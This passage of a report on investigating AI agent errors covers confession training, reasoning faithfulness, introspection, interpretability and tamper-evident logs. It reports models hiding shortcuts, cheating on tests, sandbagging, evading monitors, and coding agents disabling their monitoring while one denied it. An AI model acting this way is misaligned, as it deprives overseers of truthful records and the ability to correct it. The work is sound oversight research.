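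Agents could also report on each other. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that agents file reports about incidents they cause or witness, because the company that runs an agent may not see the effects of that agent's actions. For example, a supplier's agent might notice that a hospital which usually orders every week has ordered nothing. The proposal includes filters, since agents could otherwise flood analysts with worthless reports.

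### Training a model to confess

The remaining trigger is the agent's own report. In December 2025, OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* described a way to train models to make such reports. After answering, the model receives a further message requesting what OpenAI calls a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

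During training, a second model scores the confession only for honesty. This score does not affect the answer's score, so a model that cheats on a task and admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating and receives another for the admission.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to make the letter look right. In its confession, it reported that it had missed the word counts.

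OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The total includes cases in which the model behaved well, so it failed to confess in a higher share of the cases in which it misbehaved. That share would be 8.8% if the model misbehaved in half of all cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

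OpenAI tested whether a model that learns to fool the judge of its answers also learns to fool the judge of its confessions. It used the same weak judge, one that was bad at counting words, for both. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest why a model that cheats might still confess. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance. The model gets more reward on average by cheating. When it then has to confess, a lie might fool the judge half the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and if the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, an honest confession gets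 more reward on average than a lie.

This argument works best for deliberate cheating, because the model has something definite to reveal. OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, when instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Human-factors analysts are mainly interested in these mistakes. The hospital agent may have believed that it had followed every instruction, in which case its confession would report no error.

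Barak and colleagues reported further tests in January 2026, after an improved training run. On most of the tests, the model admitted its bad behaviour more often than it had before training. It seemed to do worse on one test, where a high score would stop its developers from releasing it, so it had a reason to answer badly on purpose. In most of these apparent failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but left out the reason, so a human-factors analyst would have a record of the error but not its cause.

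They also found that a monitor that read confessions was often worse than one that read the reasoning text at detecting whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, though confessions helped in some cases. A confession has a fixed structure, so it may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. But the method also worked on models that wrote no reasoning text.

*Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026) trained models to reveal hidden objectives when questioned. Detection reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means that the questioning found every hidden objective and made no false detections. The untrained model lied under the same questioning and scored 0. The details of the objectives were harder to get, and the trained models revealed between 28% and 100% of them. A model can report a hidden objective if it is willing to, but it can't report a mistake it hasn't noticed.

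A system may also be unwilling to report its own errors. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, repeatedly added instructions for its future iterations on how to conceal mistakes from testers. This is a good reason to combine an agent's own reports with triggers it doesn't control.

Aviation has relied on voluntary reports for decades. In the United States, pilots and controllers can describe their own mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator usually imposes no penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

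Confession training similarly doesn't count an admission against the model that makes it, and unlike the aviation scheme, it also covers deliberate misconduct. Pilots choose what to report and describe it freely, so they might mention a confusing runway sign that no form would have asked about, whereas the model reports whenever someone asks, under fixed headings. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists the balance between structured categories and open-ended reports as an unsolved question. A hospital could use both by adding a final field where the agent describes anything that made the task harder than it should have been.

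### How many flags would be real?

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. It flags 80% of the wrong ones and 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct decisions | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Analysts get 278 flags, of which 80, or 29%, are real. If each flag takes 20 minutes to check, they spend 66 hours on false alarms. False alarms outnumber real flags because the 2% false-alarm rate applies to 99 times as many decisions as the 80% detection rate.

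The proportion of flags that are real falls as the agent makes fewer errors. If only 10 of the 10,000 decisions were wrong and the flagging rates stayed the same, the agent would produce 8 real flags and about 200 false ones, so about 4% would be real. With the original 100 errors, lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would make about 62% of flags real.

The 20 unflagged errors may also differ from the 80 flagged ones. Suppose 60 of the 100 errors were broken instructions and 40 were misunderstandings, and the agent flagged 58 of the first kind and 22 of the second. Misunderstandings would make up 28% of the flagged errors but 40% of all errors. An analyst who counted only the flags would underestimate how common misunderstandings are, and that is the kind of mistake that left the hospital without supplies.

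Analysts have to check some unflagged decisions to find the remaining errors. This is slow because only about one in 486 of these decisions is wrong. A random sample of 500 would contain one error on average and would have about a 35% chance of containing none. A second trigger that works differently, such as comparing each stock figure with the previous day's forecast, would probably find more errors with less work than random sampling. A second language model reading the same log might miss the same date.

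## Do the records show how the system really reached its decisions?

Suppose the analyst investigating the postponed hospital order has the log, the reasoning text, a self-report and the activations. The reasoning text and the self-report explain the decision only if they are faithful to how the system made it, and the activations explain it only if someone can read them correctly. Psychologists had a similar problem with people's accounts of their own thinking long before language models existed.

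### The dispute about people

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected experiments in which people gave wrong reasons for their own behaviour. In one, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

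Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe the process behind a choice, so they offer a reason that fits common ideas about why people do things. Their best evidence was that outsiders who knew only the description of an experiment tended to guess the same reasons the participants gave, which suggests the participants were guessing too.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of a report depends on what researchers ask for and when. In their theory, people can report whatever they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. Someone who multiplies 36 by 24 aloud will mention the intermediate results, and talking may slow the work without changing its steps. Reports become less reliable when researchers wait until people have forgotten what they were thinking. Asking people to explain themselves also makes reports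 less reliable, because they then have to work out an answer. Practice makes reports less complete, since experts carry out familiar steps without attending to them.

The shoppers' mistake is consistent with this theory. If they never attended to the position of the stockings, they had nothing to report about it and were likely to guess when asked for their reasons. An analyst who accepts both papers would ask people to say what they are thinking as they work, and would be wary of asking them why they did something.

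### How much of this applies to a language model

Nisbett and Wilson's warning applies to language models, which have learned from human writing full of plausible reasons for doing things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another calculated that its last digit was 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it instead described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

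*Looking Inward* (2024), by Binder, Chua and colleagues, repeated the comparison with outsiders. The researchers trained a Llama model to predict its own answers to simple prompts, and trained GPT-4o to predict Llama's answers from the same examples. Llama was correct 48.5% of the time and GPT-4o was correct 31.8% of the time, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. Llama therefore seemed to have some information about itself that an outsider couldn't learn from those examples. The researchers did not find this advantage on more complex tasks.

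Ericsson and Simon's reassurance is harder to apply to neural networks, because it depends on a theory of human short-term memory. A network may not necessarily keep the information it is using in a form it can put into words. There is some evidence that language models partly do. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers from May and June 2026, summarises Anthropic's work with a tool called the Jacobian lens. That work found a small set of concepts that a model can put into words and that carry its reasoning when a problem takes several steps. Other processing is more automatic. If that is right, a model might be able to report the steps of a calculation but not the influence of a date it never reasoned about, much as the shoppers couldn't report the effect of position.

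AI systems also have advantages over people as research subjects. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that they produce logs, reasoning text and activations that make their work easier to audit than equivalent human work, and that people would not accept continuous monitoring. An analyst can also give one model the same choice hundreds of times, whereas Nisbett and Wilson had to infer the effect of an item's position from the choices of many shoppers and couldn't tell which of them it had swayed.

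### Testing faithfulness with planted hints

The usual test of faithfulness checks whether a model's explanation mentions a hint that it used. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question without the hint, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

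A model given a hint may still change some answers by chance. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions and never chooses C. When it is given a hint pointing to C, 30 answers change to C and 10 change to the other two options it had not chosen. Those 10 changes average 5 per option, so about 5 of the changes to C were probably chance and the hint caused about 25. If the reasoning text mentions the hint in 10 of the 30 cases, the model is faithful in about 10/25 = 40% of the cases where the hint changed its answer.

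Turpin, Michael and colleagues published an influential early version of this test, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). One kind of hint was a series of worked examples whose correct answer was always A, and another was a user's remark suggesting an answer. The hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of task. Of the 426 explanations the researchers read that supported the hinted answer, only one mentioned the hint.

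The explanations were often convincing. In one question, the model had to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting from outside the eighteen was plausible. Without the hint, it wrote that this was part of football and answered yes. With the hint, it wrote that "eighteen" probably referred to a different sport and answered no. An analyst who saw only the second explanation would conclude that the model's knowledge of football was limited.

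These models wrote reasoning text only because the prompt asked for it. Later models have been trained with rewards for reasoning their way to correct answers, which should make them rely more on the text. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these later models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both rates are far higher than one in 426, but the two studies used different hints, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The unfaithful explanations were longer on average than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

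The same researchers trained models in six environments where a flaw in the scoring gave them full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it in fewer than 2%.

A more recent study examined cheating that researchers hadn't planted. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five leading models 475 cybersecurity tests each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). All five models cheated, for example by looking up answers online or probing the evaluation software. When the researchers asked about the cheating, the models' answers both identified it and described it as wrong less than half the time.

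The reasoning text didn't supply the missing information. Some models wrote almost nothing before the step in question, since the model itself determines how much reasoning it writes for each action. Others wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. The researchers found the cheating by using a monitor to search the logs, and AISI describes its count as a lower bound because the monitor may have missed some cases.

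AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone. But an unintentional omission harms a human-factors analysis as much as a lie would. The hospital agent has no obvious motive to hide the date of the stock figure, but its record would still leave out the information that explains the error.

Hint tests measure only whether a model mentions one influence that researchers chose, such as a professor's opinion. A model may leave that influence out and still describe the rest of its reasoning accurately. It may also mention the professor's opinion every time but leave out subtler influences, such as the order of the options.

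### When a model has to write its reasoning down

Many researchers think that hint tests make reasoning text look less useful than it is. A hint that gives away the answer is easy to use, so the model doesn't need to write anything about it. With a harder problem, the model has less choice about whether to write out its reasoning. A model with 80 layers can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces a token, so a longer chain of steps has to continue through the text.

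In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish text that justifies an answer the model could have reached anyway from text the model uses to work out its answer. They tested the second kind by making the undesirable behaviour difficult enough to require written reasoning. Models could still hide the behaviour from a monitor, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

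The newer evidence is broadly consistent with this. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a commentary on Google's safety documents, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning text when it has a motive to, but that it then performs worse on hard tasks.

The hospital order is an easy task. A current model can divide 40 by 10 without writing out any steps, and it can overlook a date the same way. If the agent had to schedule 300 items with different rates of use, around a shared delivery van and within a monthly budget, it would probably have to write out much of the plan, and an analyst could follow it. Many of the errors that interest human-factors analysts are more like the overlooked date, which can happen without any written steps.

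More tasks are also becoming easy for AI systems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Researchers who defend reasoning text are mostly defending monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. A monitor can detect sabotage if the plan appears anywhere in the text, even if half the stated reasons are wrong, but an analyst who wants to know why the hospital agent relied on an old figure needs the stated reasons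 to be accurate.

### Can a model report on its own internal state?

A model's self-report could be faithful even when its reasoning text omits part of the reasoning, if the model can detect what is going on inside itself. To test this, researchers need to know what the model is "thinking about", and they usually don't. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), published by Anthropic, solved this problem by inserting a known concept into the model's internal activations.

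The method, concept injection, starts with a list of numbers that stands for a concept such as bread. The researcher records the model's activations while it processes the word, and subtracts the average of its activations for many other words:

*v* = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words

The researcher then gives the model an unrelated conversation and adds the result to its activations *h* at one layer:

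*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here α sets the strength of the injection. Researchers tell the model that they may have injected a thought, and ask it to report whether it notices one and what it is about. An answer counts only if the model reports the injection before the concept has affected its words. Otherwise it could infer the injection from its own strange output, as an outside observer could.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models in the study, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer and strength. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. So a yes was good evidence and a no was weak. If an analyst starts out thinking that a concept is equally likely to be present or absent, a no leaves the probability that it is present at

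(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%

which is hardly lower than before. A weakly active concept during ordinary work might be even harder to detect than an injected one.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles an accident interview. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as its own and explained why it had written it. This suggests that the model judged its intentions partly by checking its earlier internal state, which is a real form of introspection, although it made up the explanation.

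Hahami, Jain and Sinha tested how robust the ability is in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025). They got the same 20% from a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters, but the result collapsed when they changed the task slightly, for example by asking the model to pick the injected concept from a list. The model was much better at judging how strong an injection was. It chose correctly among four strengths up to 70% of the time, against 25% by chance.

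*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that the ability comes from the later stages of training, not the initial training on large amounts of text. Models could also detect more than they normally reported, and detection improved when researchers suppressed the models' tendency to refuse requests. Developers might therefore be able to train for better introspection. For now, an analyst could treat the hospital agent's statement that it noticed the date as a lead to test by replay, but shouldn't conclude much from a statement that it didn't notice.

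### How accurate are readings of the activations?

An analyst could read the model's activations directly instead of relying on its own account. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to find one piece of information, have the clearest accuracy figures. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes to detect dishonest replies from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Given one honest and one deceptive reply chosen at random, the probe scored the deceptive one higher 96% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the test. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies.

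The researchers still considered this too weak to be a robust defence against deception. The deception in the tests was also fairly clear-cut, and they already knew which replies were deceptive. An analyst can't assume the same accuracy for a subtler question, such as whether the hospital agent treated a figure as current.

Tools that try to find everything in a model at once have had more problems. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how enthusiasm for dictionaries of features faded in 2024 and 2025. Different teams produced different dictionaries for the same model. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no apparent connection. The dictionaries were also generally no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection. An analyst who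 found a feature called "out-of-date information" in the hospital agent's record would have to check what else activated it.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the individual neurons of large models are much easier to understand than most researchers had thought. In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but thinks the readers who declared the field's central problem nearly solved were too excited. He also warns against comparing the 90% with an earlier figure of 1.7%, because they measure different things. Even with a correct label on every neuron, an analyst would have to work out which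 neurons changed the decision.

Tools that turn activations into English are the easiest to use. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that other methods confirmed these findings. That confirmation was necessary because the tool's training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. A false detail could survive if the reconstructor, which rebuilds the activations from the description, learned to ignore it.

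The Jacobian lens instead estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's later output, and uses this to show which concepts the model is ready to put into words. The original version averages these estimates over many positions in many texts, and some positions contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version that sorts the activations into groups and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. This version was better at showing the intermediate results in a model's reasoning. If the hospital agent had briefly represented "restocked" on the way to its answer, such a lens might show it.

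Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work to research that can help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving feasible, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

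A reading of a system's internal state is stronger evidence if changing that state also changes the system's behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 at first showed a misalignment rate of 0% in Anthropic's tests. The model was recognising the tests and choosing the most ethical action. Researchers found a direction in its activations that represented being tested and subtracted it, the reverse of injecting a concept, and the rate rose to about 8%. An analyst could similarly add a direction for "this figure is old" to the hospital agent's activations. If the agent then placed the order, it would at least be able to act on the information, and the original fault would more likely be that it hadn't registered the date's importance.

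### Training can teach a model to leave things out

Developers can unintentionally make a model's reasoning text less reliable as a record. If they penalise a model for writing that it will cheat, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. OpenAI showed in March 2025 that a model trained with this kind of penalty could learn to hide its intentions and continue cheating.

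Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google measured the effect in a training run where it had accidentally applied a shortcut-taking penalty to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning text, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent. Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start there would be 126 at the end:

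| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning text | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

An analyst who counted only the shortcuts that the model mentioned would think that its behaviour had improved by about 10%.

The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any released model. But mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grading process had no access to the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the decline. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

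A hospital could create the same pressure on a smaller scale. If it regularly retrained its agent and penalised any reasoning that mentioned uncertainty about stock figures, the agent might write more confidently without being more careful. A rule that keeps the analysts' records out of training would avoid this, much as confession training avoids penalising admissions.

A model can also learn from its training data to evade monitoring. *AI Safety at the Frontier* summarises research in which models trained on descriptions of reasoning monitors later evaded them. Accident reports that explain how analysts caught an agent's mistakes could have the same effect if developers used them as training data.

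### When a model suspects a test

Models can behave differently when they think they are being tested, as people can when they know they are being watched. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

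Those are only the cases that researchers could detect. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic, in its 2026 Risk Report, accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The natural language autoencoders' findings in Claude Opus 4.6 also suggest this, because the model's text contained no sign that it suspected a test.

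A model's suspicion that it is being watched can also change the reasons in the record. Mowshowitz quotes reasoning in which Gemini 4 Argon decides against hijacking a compiler because doing so would make it a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. This reasoning may faithfully show how the model decided, but it depends on the model's belief that researchers are watching, so it gives little idea of what the model would do without that belief, for example in a hospital at night.

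OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so suspecting a test does not always make models behave better. One possible explanation is that models ignore warnings they take to be part of an exercise. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what the model thinks a test is for. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

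Replay and the questioning of copies, the two methods an analyst would rely on to check everything else, can mislead if the copy suspects a test. When OpenAI reruns agents on past work, another language model imitates the tools, and inconsistencies in its replies can reveal that the setting is artificial. A copy of the hospital agent that suspects a test may check dates more carefully than the original did. If the original agent overlooks an old date in 10% of real decisions but its copies do so in 2% of replays, an analyst who trusted the replays would wrongly conclude that the original error was a rare lapse.

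The analyst can test whether the replay setting affects the system's copies by replaying a few hundred ordinary decisions with nothing changed. If the copies' choices differ from the original ones no more than chance would explain, the setting probably isn't affecting them much. If the copies are noticeably more careful, the analyst should correct for that or build a more realistic replay before drawing conclusions about the accident.

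### What experts expect to happen to these records

Most of these problems could get worse. For *Loss of Oversight*, a report AISI published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profits and universities. They concluded that current oversight depends on features of today's systems that may not last, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate.

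The report covers several kinds of evidence about a system, including its behaviour, reasoning text, activations and memory. It describes reasoning text as the most informative at present, but under significant pressure. Records of actions alone provide a minimum level of oversight, which works best when the harm is obvious. Methods that read activations are a promising backstop but aren't mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. These findings concern the period before AI fully automates AI research, and the report does not rate the risks for systems far beyond human ability.

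Investigators can still learn a lot from today's systems. Existing techniques largely work well on them, according to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report. The experts disagreed about what will happen next.

One disagreement concerns latent reasoning, in which a model does all its intermediate work internally instead of writing it out. If such models replace current ones, the reasoning column of a decision record would be empty, and an analyst would have to rely on self-reports and activations. Current agents also keep their memories as text notes, but future ones might store them as lists of numbers or keep adjusting their own networks between tasks. An analyst might then be unable to read the hospital agent's belief that shelves are usually restocked on Tuesdays.

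The experts also disagreed about whether it will be enough to watch what systems do and block or undo suspicious actions. Those who think so can worry less about losing reasoning text. But their goal is to prevent harm, and a log of a blocked order doesn't show why the agent placed it. Human-factors analysts would still want the reasoning text, even if a safety case could be made without it.

Some experts doubted that tests which tempt a model to misbehave are meaningful, because models often recognise them. Others questioned whether models trained to be honest, or to make their reasoning clearer, would still do so in real work. A model could learn to be open only in situations that resemble its training. The usefulness of self-reports depends heavily on whether this happens. Researchers can test for it by comparing what agents admit with logs from ordinary work, as AISI did with cheating.

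There was also disagreement about how far models will come to use concepts that people don't have. A probe or a written description can only express an internal state in human terms. If the agent grouped stock items by a property that hospital staff have no word for, a fluent description of its activations could be misleading even if no part of it was obviously wrong.

AISI has since tracked many of these features in its tests of new models. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

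Other changes may go unnoticed because nobody measures them. Cheng gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning text. The benchmark that revealed this didn't exist when Google released the model, so organisations already saving its reasoning text couldn't know how easily the model could shape the record.

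## How can the record be kept complete, unaltered and private?

An analyst can lose the explanation of a mistake if somebody deletes the one entry that mentioned the age of the stock figure, even if everything the AI system wrote was true. A log can also survive complete and unaltered but contain false reasons. Techniques for protecting a log can show that an entry is exactly what the recorder wrote on Thursday at 9:02, but not that it accurately describes how the model made its decision.

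### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its coding agents had weakened the systems that monitored them. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent was told not to send messages and took this as a reason to suppress automatic alerts to the security team. The second agent removed a program's monitoring while rewriting the program to match another, then told its user it hadn't removed the monitoring.

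Both agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring and decided that their routine instructions allowed them to weaken it, according to an OpenAI statement in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. OpenAI did not rate these incidents among its most severe. It had no satisfying explanation for what the agents did, and was testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for ways to justify doing so. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* adds that OpenAI had seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

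The first agent may simply have misjudged how far an instruction extended, which a human-factors analyst would class as an error of understanding. The motive hardly matters for storing logs, because a log deleted by mistake leaves the same gap as one deleted on purpose. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reports a cybersecurity researcher's warning that monitoring is unreliable if the monitored agent can disable it. The denial is another reason for caution, since OpenAI could contradict the agent only because it had other evidence of what the agent had done.

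A hospital can reduce this risk by having the scaffold immediately send each new entry to a separate computer that the agent can't log into. The scaffold's account there should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. If the agent needs to look up its earlier actions, it can read a copy.

The agent could still act by a route that the scaffold doesn't record. To prevent this, the hospital could have its suppliers accept orders only from the program that writes the log. An agent that switched off the recorder then couldn't order anything. But an ordinary fault in the recorder would also stop the hospital's orders. NovaFabric avoids this by letting the agent carry on without a recording. The hospital has to decide whether an unrecorded order would do more harm than one that is never placed.

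Separate storage protects the log from the agent, but hospital staff can still edit it, and may have reasons to after an accident.

### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and with a good function, nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same hash.

In a hash chain, the recorder calculates each entry's hash from the new record and the previous entry's hash:

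*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), record *i*)

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the number in the new record and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0.

| Entry | Record | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stock figure: 40 boxes | 37 × 0 + 40 = 40 | 040 |
| 2 | Age of the figure: 3 days | 37 × 40 + 3 = 1,483 | 483 |
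| 3 | Boxes ordered: 0 | 37 × 483 + 0 = 17,871 | 871 |

Suppose someone changes the age from 3 days to 0 to make the agent's decision look reasonable. An analyst who recalculates the second hash gets 480, which doesn't match the stored 483. If the person also replaces 483 with 480, the analyst gets 760 for the third hash, which doesn't match the stored 871. To hide the change, the person has to recalculate every later hash.

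The toy function is easy to cheat, because an age of 1,003 days would also give 483. Real recorders use functions such as SHA-256, whose hashes are 64 characters long in base 16.

A mismatch can come from a software change as well as from tampering. The documentation for *waxseal*, an open-source logging tool, describes a system whose builders added fields to the hashed data without marking which entries used the old format, so every old entry failed its check. An analyst who finds a broken chain should therefore check whether the software changed before accusing anyone.

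### Deleted entries and outside witnesses

Anyone who controls the whole file can rebuild the chain after deleting an entry. If someone on the hospital's staff deletes the second entry above and recalculates the hashes, the remaining two are 040 and 480, and they pass every check. The chain also can't show that the recorder left out an entry.

An outside witness makes deletion harder to hide. The witness periodically stores the number of entries in the chain and the latest hash, which in the example are 3 and 871. The rebuilt chain has only two entries. If the staff member adds an invented entry to restore the count, the last hash will almost certainly not be 871. If the log has grown to 500 entries by the next visit, the witness can still check that the third entry has the hash 871.

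Brian Kuan's open-source program *halo-record* (2026) works this way. It writes an entry for each tool call, model call, use of data and approval, and chains the entries with SHA-256 hashes, starting from 64 zeros. Anyone with the file can check the chain without a password or secret key. A witness receives only the count and the latest hash, so it receives no information about patients or stock.

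The hospital could run the witness itself, but a patient's lawyer would want an independent one. Kuan plans to fund the project by running a hosted witness, according to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, so Kuan has a commercial interest in the argument for independence. The argument is still sound, and others have reached the same conclusion. A draft specification submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, states that the service keeping an agent's log is not a trusted party. It requires witnesses to publish their signatures where that service can't control them.

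If the witness stores new values only once an hour and the hospital agent finishes its run in two minutes, somebody may have most of an hour to rewrite the record of the whole run. The witness needs so little data that the scaffold could send it the values at the end of every run, or even after every entry.

Digital signatures offer some further protection. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026), whose author is building a tool for this, recommends signing every action with a secret key that the agent doesn't hold. An agent that gained access to the file could recalculate the hashes but couldn't forge the signatures, although a member of staff with the key could do both.

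None of this helps with an entry that the recorder never wrote. To find such a gap, an analyst needs records that other organisations made independently. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that a tool provider sees only the part of an agent's activity that concerns its own service, but that is often enough. The supplier can confirm whether it received an order on Thursday, and if the model developer's bill lists 50 calls but the log contains 49, a call is missing from the log.

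Outside records can be useful even when nobody created them for this purpose. In 2026 researchers found that OpenAI agents had left about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant wiki for German software developers. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

There are many proposed formats for agent logs. The IETF draft *Agent Action Receipts* (2026) refers to at least seven others, one of which gives every entry a sequence number and has an independent custodian keep the log. Another, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), requires fields for the agent's identity, the type of action and its outcome. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so these are proposals and not agreed standards. An investigator who has to combine logs from a hospital, its supplier and a developer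 may find that each uses a different format.

### Which evidence disappears first

In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737. The cockpit voice recorder held only two hours of sound, and nobody stopped it soon enough after the landing, so it recorded over the emergency.

An AI system can overwrite some of its evidence before it has even finished replying. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they disappear, so that investigators know what to collect first:

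| Evidence, from least to most durable | What an investigator needs in order to get it |
|---|---|
| Activations and other data in the processor's memory | Recording tools in place before the incident |
| The model's complete input | A copy saved at the time, or it usually disappears with the request |
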